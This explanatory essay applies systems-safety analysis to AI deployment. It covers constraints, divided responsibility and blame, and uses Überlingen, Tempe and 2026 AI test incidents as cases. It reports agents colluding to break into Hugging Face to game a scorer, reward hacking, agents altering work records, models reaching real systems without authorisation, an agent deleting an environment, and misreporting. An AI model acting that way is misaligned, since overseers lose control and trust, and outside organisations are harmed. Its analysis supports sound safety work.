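Doshi and colleagues tested the idea in a formal model, a mathematical description of the agent and its tools. Software searched every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. It quickly found leaks without the rules and found none with them. Under the rules, the agent could still reschedule meetings and send emails. The result depends on correct labels, and the researchers point out that labels on tools from unknown suppliers would need some independent guarantee. They had not yet built a working version.

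### What narrowing costs

The calendar rule also blocks harmless explanations. The user might be happy for colleagues to know that the clash is a dentist's appointment, but the agent can't mention it without asking. Doshi and colleagues accept less autonomy and usefulness in return for a guarantee. They limit their method to single-task agents because they think precise safety requirements are too hard to write for general-purpose ones.

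Lowering the refund agent's approval limit can quickly increase a manager's work. Suppose the shop pays 1,000 refunds a day, of which 50 are above $200. At two minutes each, approving them takes a manager 100 minutes. If the shop lowers the limit to $50 and 400 refunds now exceed it, approvals take more than 13 hours a day. The most that the agent could wrongly pay on 1,000 orders falls from $200,000 to $50,000, but the approval work increases eightfold. Doshi and colleagues warn that people who receive too many requests for confirmation stop paying attention to them, so some of the extra protection would be lost.

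Constraints can also harm customers. An agent that may only quote approved text can't help somebody with an unusual problem, and a customer who is owed money but gives up waiting for approval has suffered one of the losses that the shop set out to prevent. The difficulty is greater for the developer of a general-purpose model, because a model restricted to tasks with enforceable constraints would be much less useful. Doshi and colleagues suggest giving agents very little autonomy in some high-stakes settings, or not using them there at all.

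### Rules trained into the model

Developers can instead write down how a model should behave and train it to behave that way, as Anthropic does with the constitution for Claude. A trained-in rule such as "be honest with customers" applies to the wrong subscription price, the slow bank and many cases nobody has thought of. It can take meaning into account, because the model that follows the rule also interprets the conversation, and it applies even when a deployer adds no controls.

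Hobbs and colleagues included rules of this kind even for an aircraft. They list four *soft* constraints, which engineers can use in training but the monitor doesn't enforce. One is to stay out of the turbulent air behind the other aircraft. Lingering there can damage the aircraft or cause a loss of control, but passing through quickly may do no harm, so a strict ban would forbid some harmless manoeuvres. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), which applies STPA to AI tools that help with hazard analysis, also combines the two approaches. It derives 21 principles for what such a tool writes and 8 for the software around it, and ties each principle to a specific point in the code. One hazard was that the tool might email a report while errors remained unresolved. A program can prevent this without understanding the report.

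The case against relying on trained-in rules is that models don't always follow them. Anthropic's Mythos models improved greatly between versions, which supports developers who think training can make rules much more dependable, but even Mythos 5.2 overstepped its limits in about 3 per cent of the staged tests. A shop that relied on the rule would also have to retest it for every version, whereas its $200 limit works the same way with any model.

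New versions of a model don't always follow every rule better, as OpenAI found with the GPT-6.2 models' reports on their work. A payment tool cannot enforce honest reporting. The consultancy experiments suggest that a model may also follow a rule when it works alone but neglect it in a team.

A determined customer can also keep trying. If a rule holds against some trick 99 times out of 100 and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Doshi and colleagues argue similarly against relying on a second model to check the first, since a persistent attacker may need only one success.

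A second model is still useful against ordinary mistakes, though it also holds up some good answers. Suppose the shop's agent gives a million answers a year and one in 1,000 is misleading. If the checking model catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the good answers, it stops 900 misleading answers and holds up nearly 10,000 good ones. About 100 misleading answers still reach customers, and more if the two models tend to miss the same errors.

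The shop can also reduce the harm from misleading answers that reach customers. It could promise to honour anything its agent tells a customer about money, up to $200 an order. The shop, not the customer, would then bear the cost of a misleading answer within that limit. It could count these payments each week and restrict the agent if they rose.

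## Gaps and overlaps in responsibility among AI developers, deployers and users

The shop is clearly responsible for the $200 limit on the refund agent. Many other constraints on an AI service have no one responsible for them, or several parties, because a developer trains the model, a cloud company may host it, other companies supply tools, and the deployer combines these parts.

Leveson describes two ways shared control breaks down. At the boundary between two controllers' areas, each may assume the other is enforcing a constraint, so neither does. Where their areas overlap, both may act, and their commands may conflict.

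She takes one example of a gap from Jacques Leplat, who studied incidents in the steel industry. At one plant, a signal showed transport workers the state of a blast furnace. The signal broke and stayed broken because the furnace and transport departments were each waiting for the other to repair it. A similar gap contributed to the loss of the two Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq. The surveillance officer thought she had to identify and track aircraft only south of the 36th parallel, while the controller for the area north of it thought she was tracking them there too.

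### The collision over Überlingen

Both problems appear in the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the German accident investigators' account of the Überlingen collision. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo plane with two pilots and a Tupolev 154 with 69 people on board were flying at 36,000 feet on paths that crossed at right angles. Controllers in Zurich were responsible for that airspace. Both aircraft also carried TCAS, a system that tracks nearby aircraft and, if a collision threatens, directs one crew to climb and the other to descend.

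| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller again tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report their TCAS descent, but the controller does not hear |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
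| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people die |

A copilot with no duties on that flight pointed out to the Tupolev's crew that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended.

The people involved had different process models. The controller didn't know what TCAS had told either crew because the system had no automatic link to the ground. When he saw the Tupolev descending, he thought he had solved the problem and turned to another screen to deal with a third aircraft. The Tupolev's crew did not take into account that TCAS would be giving the Boeing the opposite instruction.

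The written rules didn't settle whether the Tupolev's crew should obey the controller or TCAS. Their manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS instruction, but it also described air traffic control as the basic system for avoiding collisions and TCAS as an aid when the crew had no contact with a controller. The BFU found that the international rules were incomplete and partly contradictory.

This conflict arose only because earlier protections had gaps. Two controllers were on duty in Zurich, but one had gone to rest, a habit that managers had tolerated for years. The other was covering two workstations on two radio frequencies and didn't realise that technicians' work on the radar system had disabled the visual alert for converging aircraft. Three more colleagues were in the room, one of them to support him, but he didn't know what their tasks were.

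A controller in Karlsruhe received an alert 128 seconds before the collision and tried to phone Zurich, but the lines were down. The BFU calculated that Zurich had to order the descent at least 103 seconds before the collision to keep the aircraft properly separated. With a working phone line, Karlsruhe would therefore have had 25 seconds to pass on the warning.

*Why major accidents are not due to random failures* (Elliott, 2016) describes air traffic control and TCAS as two independent barriers, which should have made a collision unlikely. They were independent in that TCAS needed nothing from the ground. But both worked by giving orders to the same pilots, and because TCAS operated independently of the ground, the controller did not learn what it had advised.

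### Who can see and change what in an AI service

The table shows a typical service built on another company's model. The details depend on the contracts, and one company may hold several of these roles.

| Party | Can usually see | Can usually change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training and test results, and some conversations | The model, its filters, and who has access |
| Cloud host | Traffic and technical logs | Network connections, hosted versions, its own filters |
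| Deployer | Conversations in its service, complaints, its own records | Instructions, tools, permissions, human approval |
| Tool provider | Requests to its tool, but not the conversation behind them | What the tool does and refuses |
| User | The answers | The requests, and whether to rely on the answers |
| Regulator | Documents, complaints, incident reports | Legal duties and penalties |

Each party sees only part of the service. If the agent misquotes a price, the shop can compare the answer with its price list but can't tell whether other companies using the same model have the same problem. The developer might notice a pattern across its customers, but it doesn't have their price lists.

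Some of the shop's constraints are therefore much easier to assign than others.

| Constraint | Who could enforce it | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| No refund above $200 without approval | The shop, through its payment tool | One |
| Retest the agent whenever the model changes | The developer knows about the change, and the shop knows the task | None, unless a contract names one |
| Instructions hidden in a supplier's web page must not steer the agent | The developer through training, the shop through permissions, the tool provider by screening pages | Several possible, perhaps none in practice |
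| Refuse dangerous requests | The developer, the host and the shop, each with filters | Several |
| Let people who are not customers report harm | The shop, the developer or the regulator | None |

A safety constraint can go unenforced even when several parties could enforce it. For example, the tool provider may pass on web pages unscreened because it expects the model to resist hidden instructions. The shop, meanwhile, may give the agent broad permissions because it expects the tool provider to screen the pages.

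When several parties control the same interaction, their controls can also block a necessary action. Suppose a customer writes that a kettle has given her an electric shock, and the shop requires its agent to send a recall notice at once. If the host's filter misclassifies her description of the injury as harmful content, it may stop the agent from replying. The filter and the agent have each worked as specified, but the customer hasn't received the recall notice.

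Gaps in responsibility can also involve the user. Dobbe recounts a crash near Williston, Florida, in May 2016, in which a Tesla on Autopilot did not brake for a lorry crossing the road, and the driver died. Tesla emphasised that drivers had to stay engaged. The NTSB found that the system could not identify the crossing lorry, and that its design let drivers rely on it too much and stop paying attention for long periods. Tesla had made the driver responsible for watching the road without ensuring that the driver did so.

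People outside a service usually see even less. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines a Dutch city's public register of the algorithms it uses. It focuses on a contractor-built program that applies written welfare law to help caseworkers decide who is eligible for benefits. Caseworkers made the final decision. The register covered the data, the legal basis, the caseworker's role and the complaints procedure. Eight people from the city, civil society groups and ombudsmen's offices took part in the study, which included workshops to map the whole arrangement. The researchers used the maps in an STPA.

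The study identified hazards that the register alone would not have shown, including declining performance and people being unable to contest a wrong decision. It was small and included none of the program's developers, but it shows that a list of components and procedures can fail to reveal whether the feedback between them works.

### How current documents divide the duties

Developers' usage policies list forbidden uses and make deployers responsible for how they use the model. A developer can withdraw access from a deployer that breaks the policy, but it must first learn of the breach through monitoring or complaints.

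Developers also publish documents that describe how a model should behave, and these mainly address conflicts. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks OpenAI's rules above the deployer's instructions, and the deployer's above the user's. Anthropic's constitution for Claude similarly gives Anthropic, deployers and users different degrees of trust, and tells Claude that it is not the only safeguard against misuse. Such a ranking would have helped the Tupolev's crew, but it works only for instructions that reach the model, so it cannot resolve a conflict between the shop's recall rule and a filter that blocks the answer afterwards. Telling the model that other safeguards exist doesn't fill gaps either, because it doesn't ensure that those safeguards are in place.

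The European Union's AI Act divides duties more explicitly. Its detailed rules apply to high-risk uses, such as deciding who receives public benefits. The *provider*, roughly the company that develops a system and offers it under its own name, must manage risks, document the system and design it so that people can oversee it. The *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor its operation and report serious incidents. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, including giving technical information to companies that build on their models.

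In STAMP's terms, the EU AI Act requires instructions to pass down and incident reports to pass up, and it specifies who is responsible when a system changes. But most of its duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, companies depend largely on contracts to divide these responsibilities.

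*Unsafe at any AUC* warns that organisations can use such divisions to shed responsibility. When a hospital asks a nurse to check a chatbot's advice, the nurse may take the blame for a dangerous drug combination that the chatbot recommended, even if the tool hid the information needed to notice it. Under the Act, deployers must give the people who oversee a high-risk system the necessary competence, training and authority. But an overseer's ability to catch errors also depends on the information the system provides, and therefore on its provider.

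### Who was responsible for isolating the tests?

Several AI companies discovered such a gap in the summer of 2026. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

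A contractor called Irregular had built the test environments. Anthropic's instructions told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected. Anthropic attributes this to a "misunderstanding" between the two companies and reports that neither knew about the connection. It names several checks that either company could have made, including testing every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the logs while the tests ran, but does not say which company had agreed to make them.

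There is a good case for holding Anthropic responsible. It had deliberately run the models without the filters used in ordinary service, to measure what the models could do. It acknowledges that this is safe only if the test is properly isolated. A company that removes one protection because another is in place should check that the second one works.

Irregular configured the environments and worked for several developers, so it was better placed than any one of them to see that a mistake affected them all. Digital Trends' *Meta confirms its AI hacked another company's system* reports that Meta also blamed a misconfiguration in a test run by Irregular, and that Irregular confirmed it was the problem Anthropic had disclosed. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to Irregular, incidents at Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were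 all one issue and it told the companies in late July. The companies announced the incidents separately over seven weeks, with Google last, so a reader could easily have counted four unrelated failures.

The feedback was also slow. The earliest incidents at Anthropic happened in April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, and had identified all three incidents by the next day. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed anything. The warning signs had been in Anthropic's records for months. In four runs, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system it had entered was real, but nobody was reading the transcripts closely enough to act on this.

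Spot checks of the transcripts would probably have missed the fault. Only six of the 141,006 runs were harmful, so a reviewer who read 1,000 at random would have had about a 4 per cent chance of seeing one. The odds of finding the fault may have been a little better, since other runs in the same environments may have shown signs of a live connection. But a technician who tried to reach an outside website from inside each environment could have found it before any model ran.

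SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* identifies a further gap in how companies buy AI testing. A typical contract specifies the targets, the excluded systems and the conditions for stopping, and assumes that the test environment behaves as both parties expect. If the contractor finds a configuration error three months later, the customer needs to know whether its own tests were affected. The commentary proposes keeping a record of every test, much as software teams log which version ran, with what configuration, and who approved it. Irregular has since described work on its set-up documentation and rechecking its environments.

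A separate incident in a UK AI Security Institute test raises the question of who should control what a model does online. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the institute had given the model internet access on purpose, so isolation was not the constraint. Those who ran the test were in the best position to decide what the model could do online and stop it from doing anything else.

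Anthropic later reported a fourth incident, also in a test built by the same contractor, and has agreed to let METR investigate all four with wide access to the transcripts. METR works for neither company involved in the misunderstanding, so it can ask both what they had assumed.

### One owner or several

The simplest remedy for a gap or conflict in responsibility is to name one owner. After the Überlingen collision, the BFU recommended that pilots follow TCAS whatever the controller says, unless doing so would be too dangerous. FlightGlobal quotes the BFU's explanation that once TCAS has issued an instruction, the only procedure is to follow it. The two aircraft receive complementary instructions, so the protection fails if either crew does something else. According to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, the international rules changed in November 2003 to give TCAS priority.

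The change did not eliminate the problem. In June 2011, two aircraft came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally of each other near Bern. According to a summary of the Swiss investigation posted on a pilots' forum (Squawk7777, 2013), one crew followed TCAS at first but then obeyed the controller. Even with a priority rule, people can receive conflicting orders and have only seconds to respond.

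Naming one owner also has a drawback, since other people may not notice the owner's mistakes. One controller was responsible for all of Zurich's airspace that night, and when he overlooked the two aircraft, no colleague was watching the same screen. The BFU therefore also recommended having at least two controllers on active duty at all times. *Unsafe at any AUC* similarly reports that organisations with strong safety records often give people partly overlapping responsibilities so that they can check one another, while making clear who decides.

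Extra reviewers, like extra guards at a nuclear site, may each feel less responsible. Suppose one careful reviewer misses 10 per cent of the faults in a test environment. Two equally careful reviewers working independently would together miss 1 per cent. But if each becomes less careful because the other is there, and so misses 40 per cent, together they miss 16 per cent, more than one careful reviewer would miss alone.

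Anthropic's response to its incidents suggests one way to avoid gaps in responsibility. The company says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". If Irregular does the same, the companies will duplicate some work, but neither will skip a check on the assumption that the other will do it.

It makes sense for each party to check for hazards as if it alone were responsible for safety, but not to issue commands that way, because the commands may conflict. In the 2002 Überlingen mid-air collision, the air traffic controller and the collision-avoidance system TCAS gave one crew opposite instructions. Adding safety controls, such as filters or monitors, can also cause interactions nobody planned, as Perrow would expect. Six controls form 15 pairs and seven form 21, so each new one may conflict with more of the existing ones.

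The harm a conflict does depends partly on the command. Sailors on an aircraft carrier can share the power to abort a landing, but the safety of climbing or descending depends on what the other aircraft does. The developer, the host and the shop can usually all have the power to stop an AI agent without conflict. But stopping can also be harmful, for example if the refund agent halted halfway through a product recall, so the shop would need someone ready to finish the job by hand.

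Sharing information creates fewer conflicts than sharing authority. The BFU wanted TCAS to send its instructions to controllers automatically, which would have shown the Zurich controller that he was contradicting TCAS without giving anyone new authority. Similarly, in a cybersecurity test, the developer and the contractor could see the same connection checks and live logs. Either company could then stop the test, but restarting it should require approval from one named person who has seen both companies' results.

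## Human error, and blaming the model for AI failures

After an accident, people tend to blame whoever last operated the system, which in aviation was usually the pilot. A finding of "pilot error" gave investigators both a cause and a remedy, because the airline could retrain or dismiss the pilot, and there seemed little reason to look further. Safety researchers have objected to this practice since the 1940s. Some writers now make the same objection when a company or journalist attributes an AI incident to a misaligned model.

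### The levers that pilots confused

During the Second World War, the American air force lost more than half as many pilots in training accidents as in combat, according to the postwar newspaper article *Pilot Error Causes Most Air Crashes*. In 1947, two air force psychologists, Paul Fitts and Richard Jones, studied 460 errors that pilots had made with cockpit controls. They collected the errors through interviews and written accounts, according to The Mobility Forum's *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer* (2022). Their laboratory also gathered 270 errors in reading instruments for a companion report, the U.S. Air Force's *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (1947). The researchers wanted to learn how to design better instruments and did not try to establish who was at fault.

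In half of the errors in the newspaper's account, pilots used the wrong control, for example lowering the wing flaps instead of the landing gear. A pilot who does this once may have been careless. But if many pilots with little else in common confuse the same two levers, the most likely cause is the design of the levers, and teaching one pilot to be more careful leaves the next pilot with the same confusing levers. Another psychologist, Alphonse Chapanis, designed controls that pilots could tell apart by touch, and conventional aircraft still have them.

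These figures can't show how often pilots made mistakes, because the researchers relied on voluntary accounts and had none from pilots whose errors had killed them. The method also depended on pilots talking freely, which people rarely do when they expect punishment.

### Error as a symptom

Sidney Dekker, one of the resilience researchers, later distinguished an old view of human error from a new one. In the old view, unreliable people cause accidents in a basically safe system, so the remedy is to discipline, retrain or replace them. In the new view, an error is a symptom of trouble elsewhere in the system. An investigator who finds an error has to explain why the action seemed sensible to the person at the time.

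The new view has roots older than aviation psychology. *Unsafe at any AUC* recounts that factory owners and machine designers once blamed injuries on workers who misused the machines. By 1915 a safety writer named Hansen was recommending guards that mechanically prevented workers from continuing until they had taken the safe step.

Reviewers still report that human failure causes between 50 and 90 per cent of accidents, depending on the industry. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (2025) collects such figures, including an American estimate of 94 per cent for road crashes, but warns that the label "human error" hides deeper problems and leads people to focus on changing individuals. The percentages also depend on how the analyst counts. A crash may require both a worn road surface and a driver who brakes late, but an analyst who allows only one cause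 per crash will usually pick the driver, because the driver acted last.

Knowing the outcome makes this worse. In the 1970s the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a historical conflict and told some of them how it had ended. Those who were told rated that ending as more likely than those who were not told did, even when he asked them to answer as if they had not known. This *hindsight bias* helps explain why, as Perrow said of Three Mile Island, earlier warnings stand out only after an accident.

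### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that people who work with automated systems can take the moral and legal blame for a system over which they had limited control, which protects the reputation of the technology. Elish calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*, after the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

Her examples include the operators at Three Mile Island. News coverage in the following weeks focused on their errors, and one Associated Press story mentioned the poor design of control rooms only at the end. The presidential commission called the problems systemic but still wrote that the accident would have been minor except for human failures.

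Her other main case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Brazil to France, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the probes that measured airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. One of the pilots pulled the nose up until the wings stalled, and the aircraft hit the sea less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected. French investigators found that the stall warning had stopped when the aircraft became so slow that its computers rejected the readings. The warning started again when the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response to the stall.

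Regulators certify the autopilot and license the pilots, but in Elish's account nobody certifies how the two work together. Since the autopilot had not malfunctioned in any way its certification recognised, only the pilots were left to blame. In *The limits of almost totally safe systems*, Oliver, Calvard and Potočnik (2017) draw the related lesson from the crash that engineers may build systems their operators cannot fully understand.

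The pilots' actions did matter, since other crews had lost their airspeed readings on similar aircraft and kept control. Elish also writes that the operators at Three Mile Island undoubtedly made the accident worse. But she objects that blaming the operator keeps people from examining the designers and managers, who often had more control. She applies the term to self-driving cars as well, including the one that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

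### The case against "the model was misaligned"

An AI model can be blamed for a failure in the same way as a pilot. Suppose the shop's agent refunds $450 without approval. The model issued the command, so it is the part nearest the harm. If the shop says that the model was misaligned, the explanation sounds complete, and nobody asks why the payment tool accepted the command. The shop then retrains the model, as airlines retrained pilots.

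Lorica (2026), in *The model may not be your biggest risk*, applied this reasoning to the attack on Hugging Face. He wrote that calling the agents "rogue" explains little, because people had decided to switch off the filters and rely on weak isolation. OpenAI published its full account eight days later, so the attack is a good test of his argument.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software, using 898 tasks called ExploitGym. The models ran as agents in test environments meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators came from two AI safety organisations,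 METR and Redwood Research.

The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. They also broke into part of OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the agents' behaviour to tendencies to cheat for a reward, refuse to give up on seemingly impossible tasks, communicate without permission, and adopt one another's goals. Nobody found signs of malice. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account of the incident told Fortune (2026) that the agent he had studied "wasn't trying to break things".

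Most of the agents already had the answers they needed, but they believed the scoring program would also check whether they had reached them in the intended way. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have raised their scores. In Leveson's terms, the agents had a wrong process model.

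Agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope, but over 90 per cent of the 533 active on the shared message board at its height joined in. A few refused and left.

One internal research model, which OpenAI never intended to release, did most of the damage. Its training partly explains this. Cheating became more common during one of its training runs, and the training sometimes rewarded the cheating. In one case, an agent that had to recreate a program copied the hidden original and received a high score.

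OpenAI had switched off its usual filters to measure the models' full ability. It already had programs that checked agents' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and it ran them on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and some of those may be impossible. These unsolved tasks were 22 per cent of the set but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

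People at OpenAI also saw signs of trouble well before the attack (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). The table draws on OpenAI's technical report.

| Date | What people at OpenAI saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent exchanging messages and going online without permission | The concern did not reach the leaders who handled the July response |
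| 27 June | A security alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Evidence that someone had taken over an internal service | They repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face's announcement of a break-in the day before | They asked, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| 19 July | Another alert inside OpenAI's own systems | They investigated, and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

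Reading this table as evidence that the on-call staff blundered in June would repeat the old view of error one level up. They had traced the hacking alert to a test of hacking, and most such alerts would have been harmless. It is more useful to ask who was supposed to decide that a test had gone too far. OpenAI has since written rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

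Hindsight may also make the remedies look more effective than they are. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But it made this estimate after studying the incident in detail and tuning its review tools to find such behaviour, so a monitor it had set up in June might have done less well.

OpenAI could test whether the model or its setting better explained the attacks, because it could run the model again under different conditions. In preliminary experiments, the model's tendency to break into outside systems fell by as much as a factor of 100 when it ran with the standing instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's commercial products, so the setting mattered a great deal. The model mattered too, since agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a released OpenAI model, played a much smaller part in the same tests. Even a hundredfold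 reduction would leave about seven of the 700 attackers, any of which might pass a discovery to others.

Blaming the model did not end the inquiry in this case. OpenAI's plan covers security, monitoring and incident response as well as training, and Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company. Lorica's focus on configuration left out part of the explanation, because OpenAI's training had rewarded the cheating.

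The pilot-error argument is stronger when applied to which parts of the incident outsiders checked. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Wijk and colleagues read over a thousand transcripts of what the agents had done, but write that OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies were outside their scope. For the decisions in the table, the public has little to rely on beyond OpenAI's own account.

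### When the company blames the user

In December 2025 part of Amazon's cloud service went down for 13 hours. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* relays a Financial Times report, based on four people familiar with the matter, that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make some changes and it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon attributed the outage to user error and called the AI tools' involvement a coincidence. Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* quotes a statement in which Amazon described "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue", and added that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem.

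A systems engineer would ask about access controls, and Amazon may be right that they were set wrongly. But the word "user" puts the blame on one engineer. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the tools had an operator's permissions, and Amazon did not require a colleague to review their changes until after the incident. If so, the engineer was working within arrangements the company had made, and is being blamed for those arrangements as well as for a product Amazon sells.

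AI's involvement in a failure may not be a coincidence even if a person could have made the same mistake. Suppose engineers and agents both choose a destructive change once in 10,000 changes. An engineer who makes 20 changes a day would take 500 working days to make 10,000, while an agent that makes 1,000 a day would take ten. The agent would be as reliable per change as the engineer, but the company would need a much stronger check on what the agent can delete.

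Amazon's later wording was a little broader. In March 2026, it told reporters that its systems had let a user error have more impact than it should have. It was commenting on a series of incidents, only one of which it said had involved AI. According to CNBC reporting summarised by Fortune (2026), internal documents had originally named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, but somebody removed the reference before a meeting about the incidents.

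People also blame AI without evidence that it was involved. On 13 November 2026, a failure in the air traffic control network stopped flights across the United States for about four hours. *AI Probably Didn't Cause the National Ground Stop* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the homeland security secretary said on television that AI was the cause. The head of the FAA had already said there was no evidence of this, according to *FAA blames Friday's ground stop on 'equipment issue' during telecoms network upgrade* (Berger and Rose, 2026). Two days after the failure, investigators were still examining routers at two sites and had not found the root cause.

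### Where a model differs from a pilot

The model resembles the levers more than the pilot who confused them, because a developer chooses how to train it and then copies the result into every service that uses it. Each pilot learned to fly separately, so one pilot's bad habit does not appear in every cockpit. If ten shops with different tools and instructions all find that the same model invents prices, the model is what they have in common. Someone who then says the model is at fault is criticising the developer's design.

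The effect of blaming the model depends on who does it. When OpenAI blamed its own model, it was admitting a fault in how it had trained that model. A shop that blames the model shifts the blame to its supplier, and may avoid questions about its own payment tool.

Elish is also concerned that blaming a pilot unfairly wrongs a person. A model has no career to lose, so the main objection to blaming it too quickly is that other causes go unexamined. But some models behave like the pilots who would not talk if they feared punishment. At least a fifth of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed a clear interest in altering the records of their work, because they expected the scorer to penalise what it found there. Training that punishes only the misconduct visible in a record may teach a model to alter the record.

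Developers can also repeat the event and change either the model or its setting while keeping the other the same, which crash investigators cannot do when the pilot has died.

| | Other models misbehave in this setting | Other models behave well in this setting |
|---|---|---|
| **The model also misbehaves elsewhere** | Look for a fault common to the models, and for separate faults in each setting | Look at the model and how its developer trained it |
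| **The model behaves well elsewhere** | Look at the setting, such as its tools, tasks and supervision | Look at how this model and this setting interact |

Calling the model misaligned is most informative in the top right cell. A deployer there could reduce the harm by tightening its own controls, but every other deployer would still have the same problem, and only the developer could correct it at the source. The attack on Hugging Face belongs nearer the bottom right, since it required both an unusually persistent model and a setting without the normal safeguards.

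Even in the top right cell, "misaligned" describes only what the model does. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would fix the cause. The investigators would need access to the developer's training records.

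## The Uber automated-vehicle death in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first pedestrian death involving an automated car. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car with its own driving system and was testing it on public roads. One employee, the operator, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency, so investigators could look for fault in both the software and the person supervising it.

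### The last six seconds

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's own records.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's classification | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
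| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; steering around it is no longer possible, and a one-second delay begins |
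| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | The delay ends; an alarm sounds and the software plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | The operator turns the wheel |

The software tracked Herzberg for more than five seconds before the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian. The car slowed slightly before the alarm only because it was due to turn right at the next junction. It hit her at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

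### What the designers had assumed

Each time an object's classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict where it would go. It therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects with no history. The software treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that bicycles and vehicles would follow their lane. It did not assign pedestrians outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. It could still predict a crossing from a pedestrian's movement, but only while it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian.

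Uber had good reason to expect people to cross there. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators said they routinely met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. Their training included motorised dummies that imitated such pedestrians, but another part of the company had left this hazard out of the software's design. That omission was a requirements flaw, but the software also made an ordinary perception error, since it was meant to recognise pedestrians and did not recognise this one.

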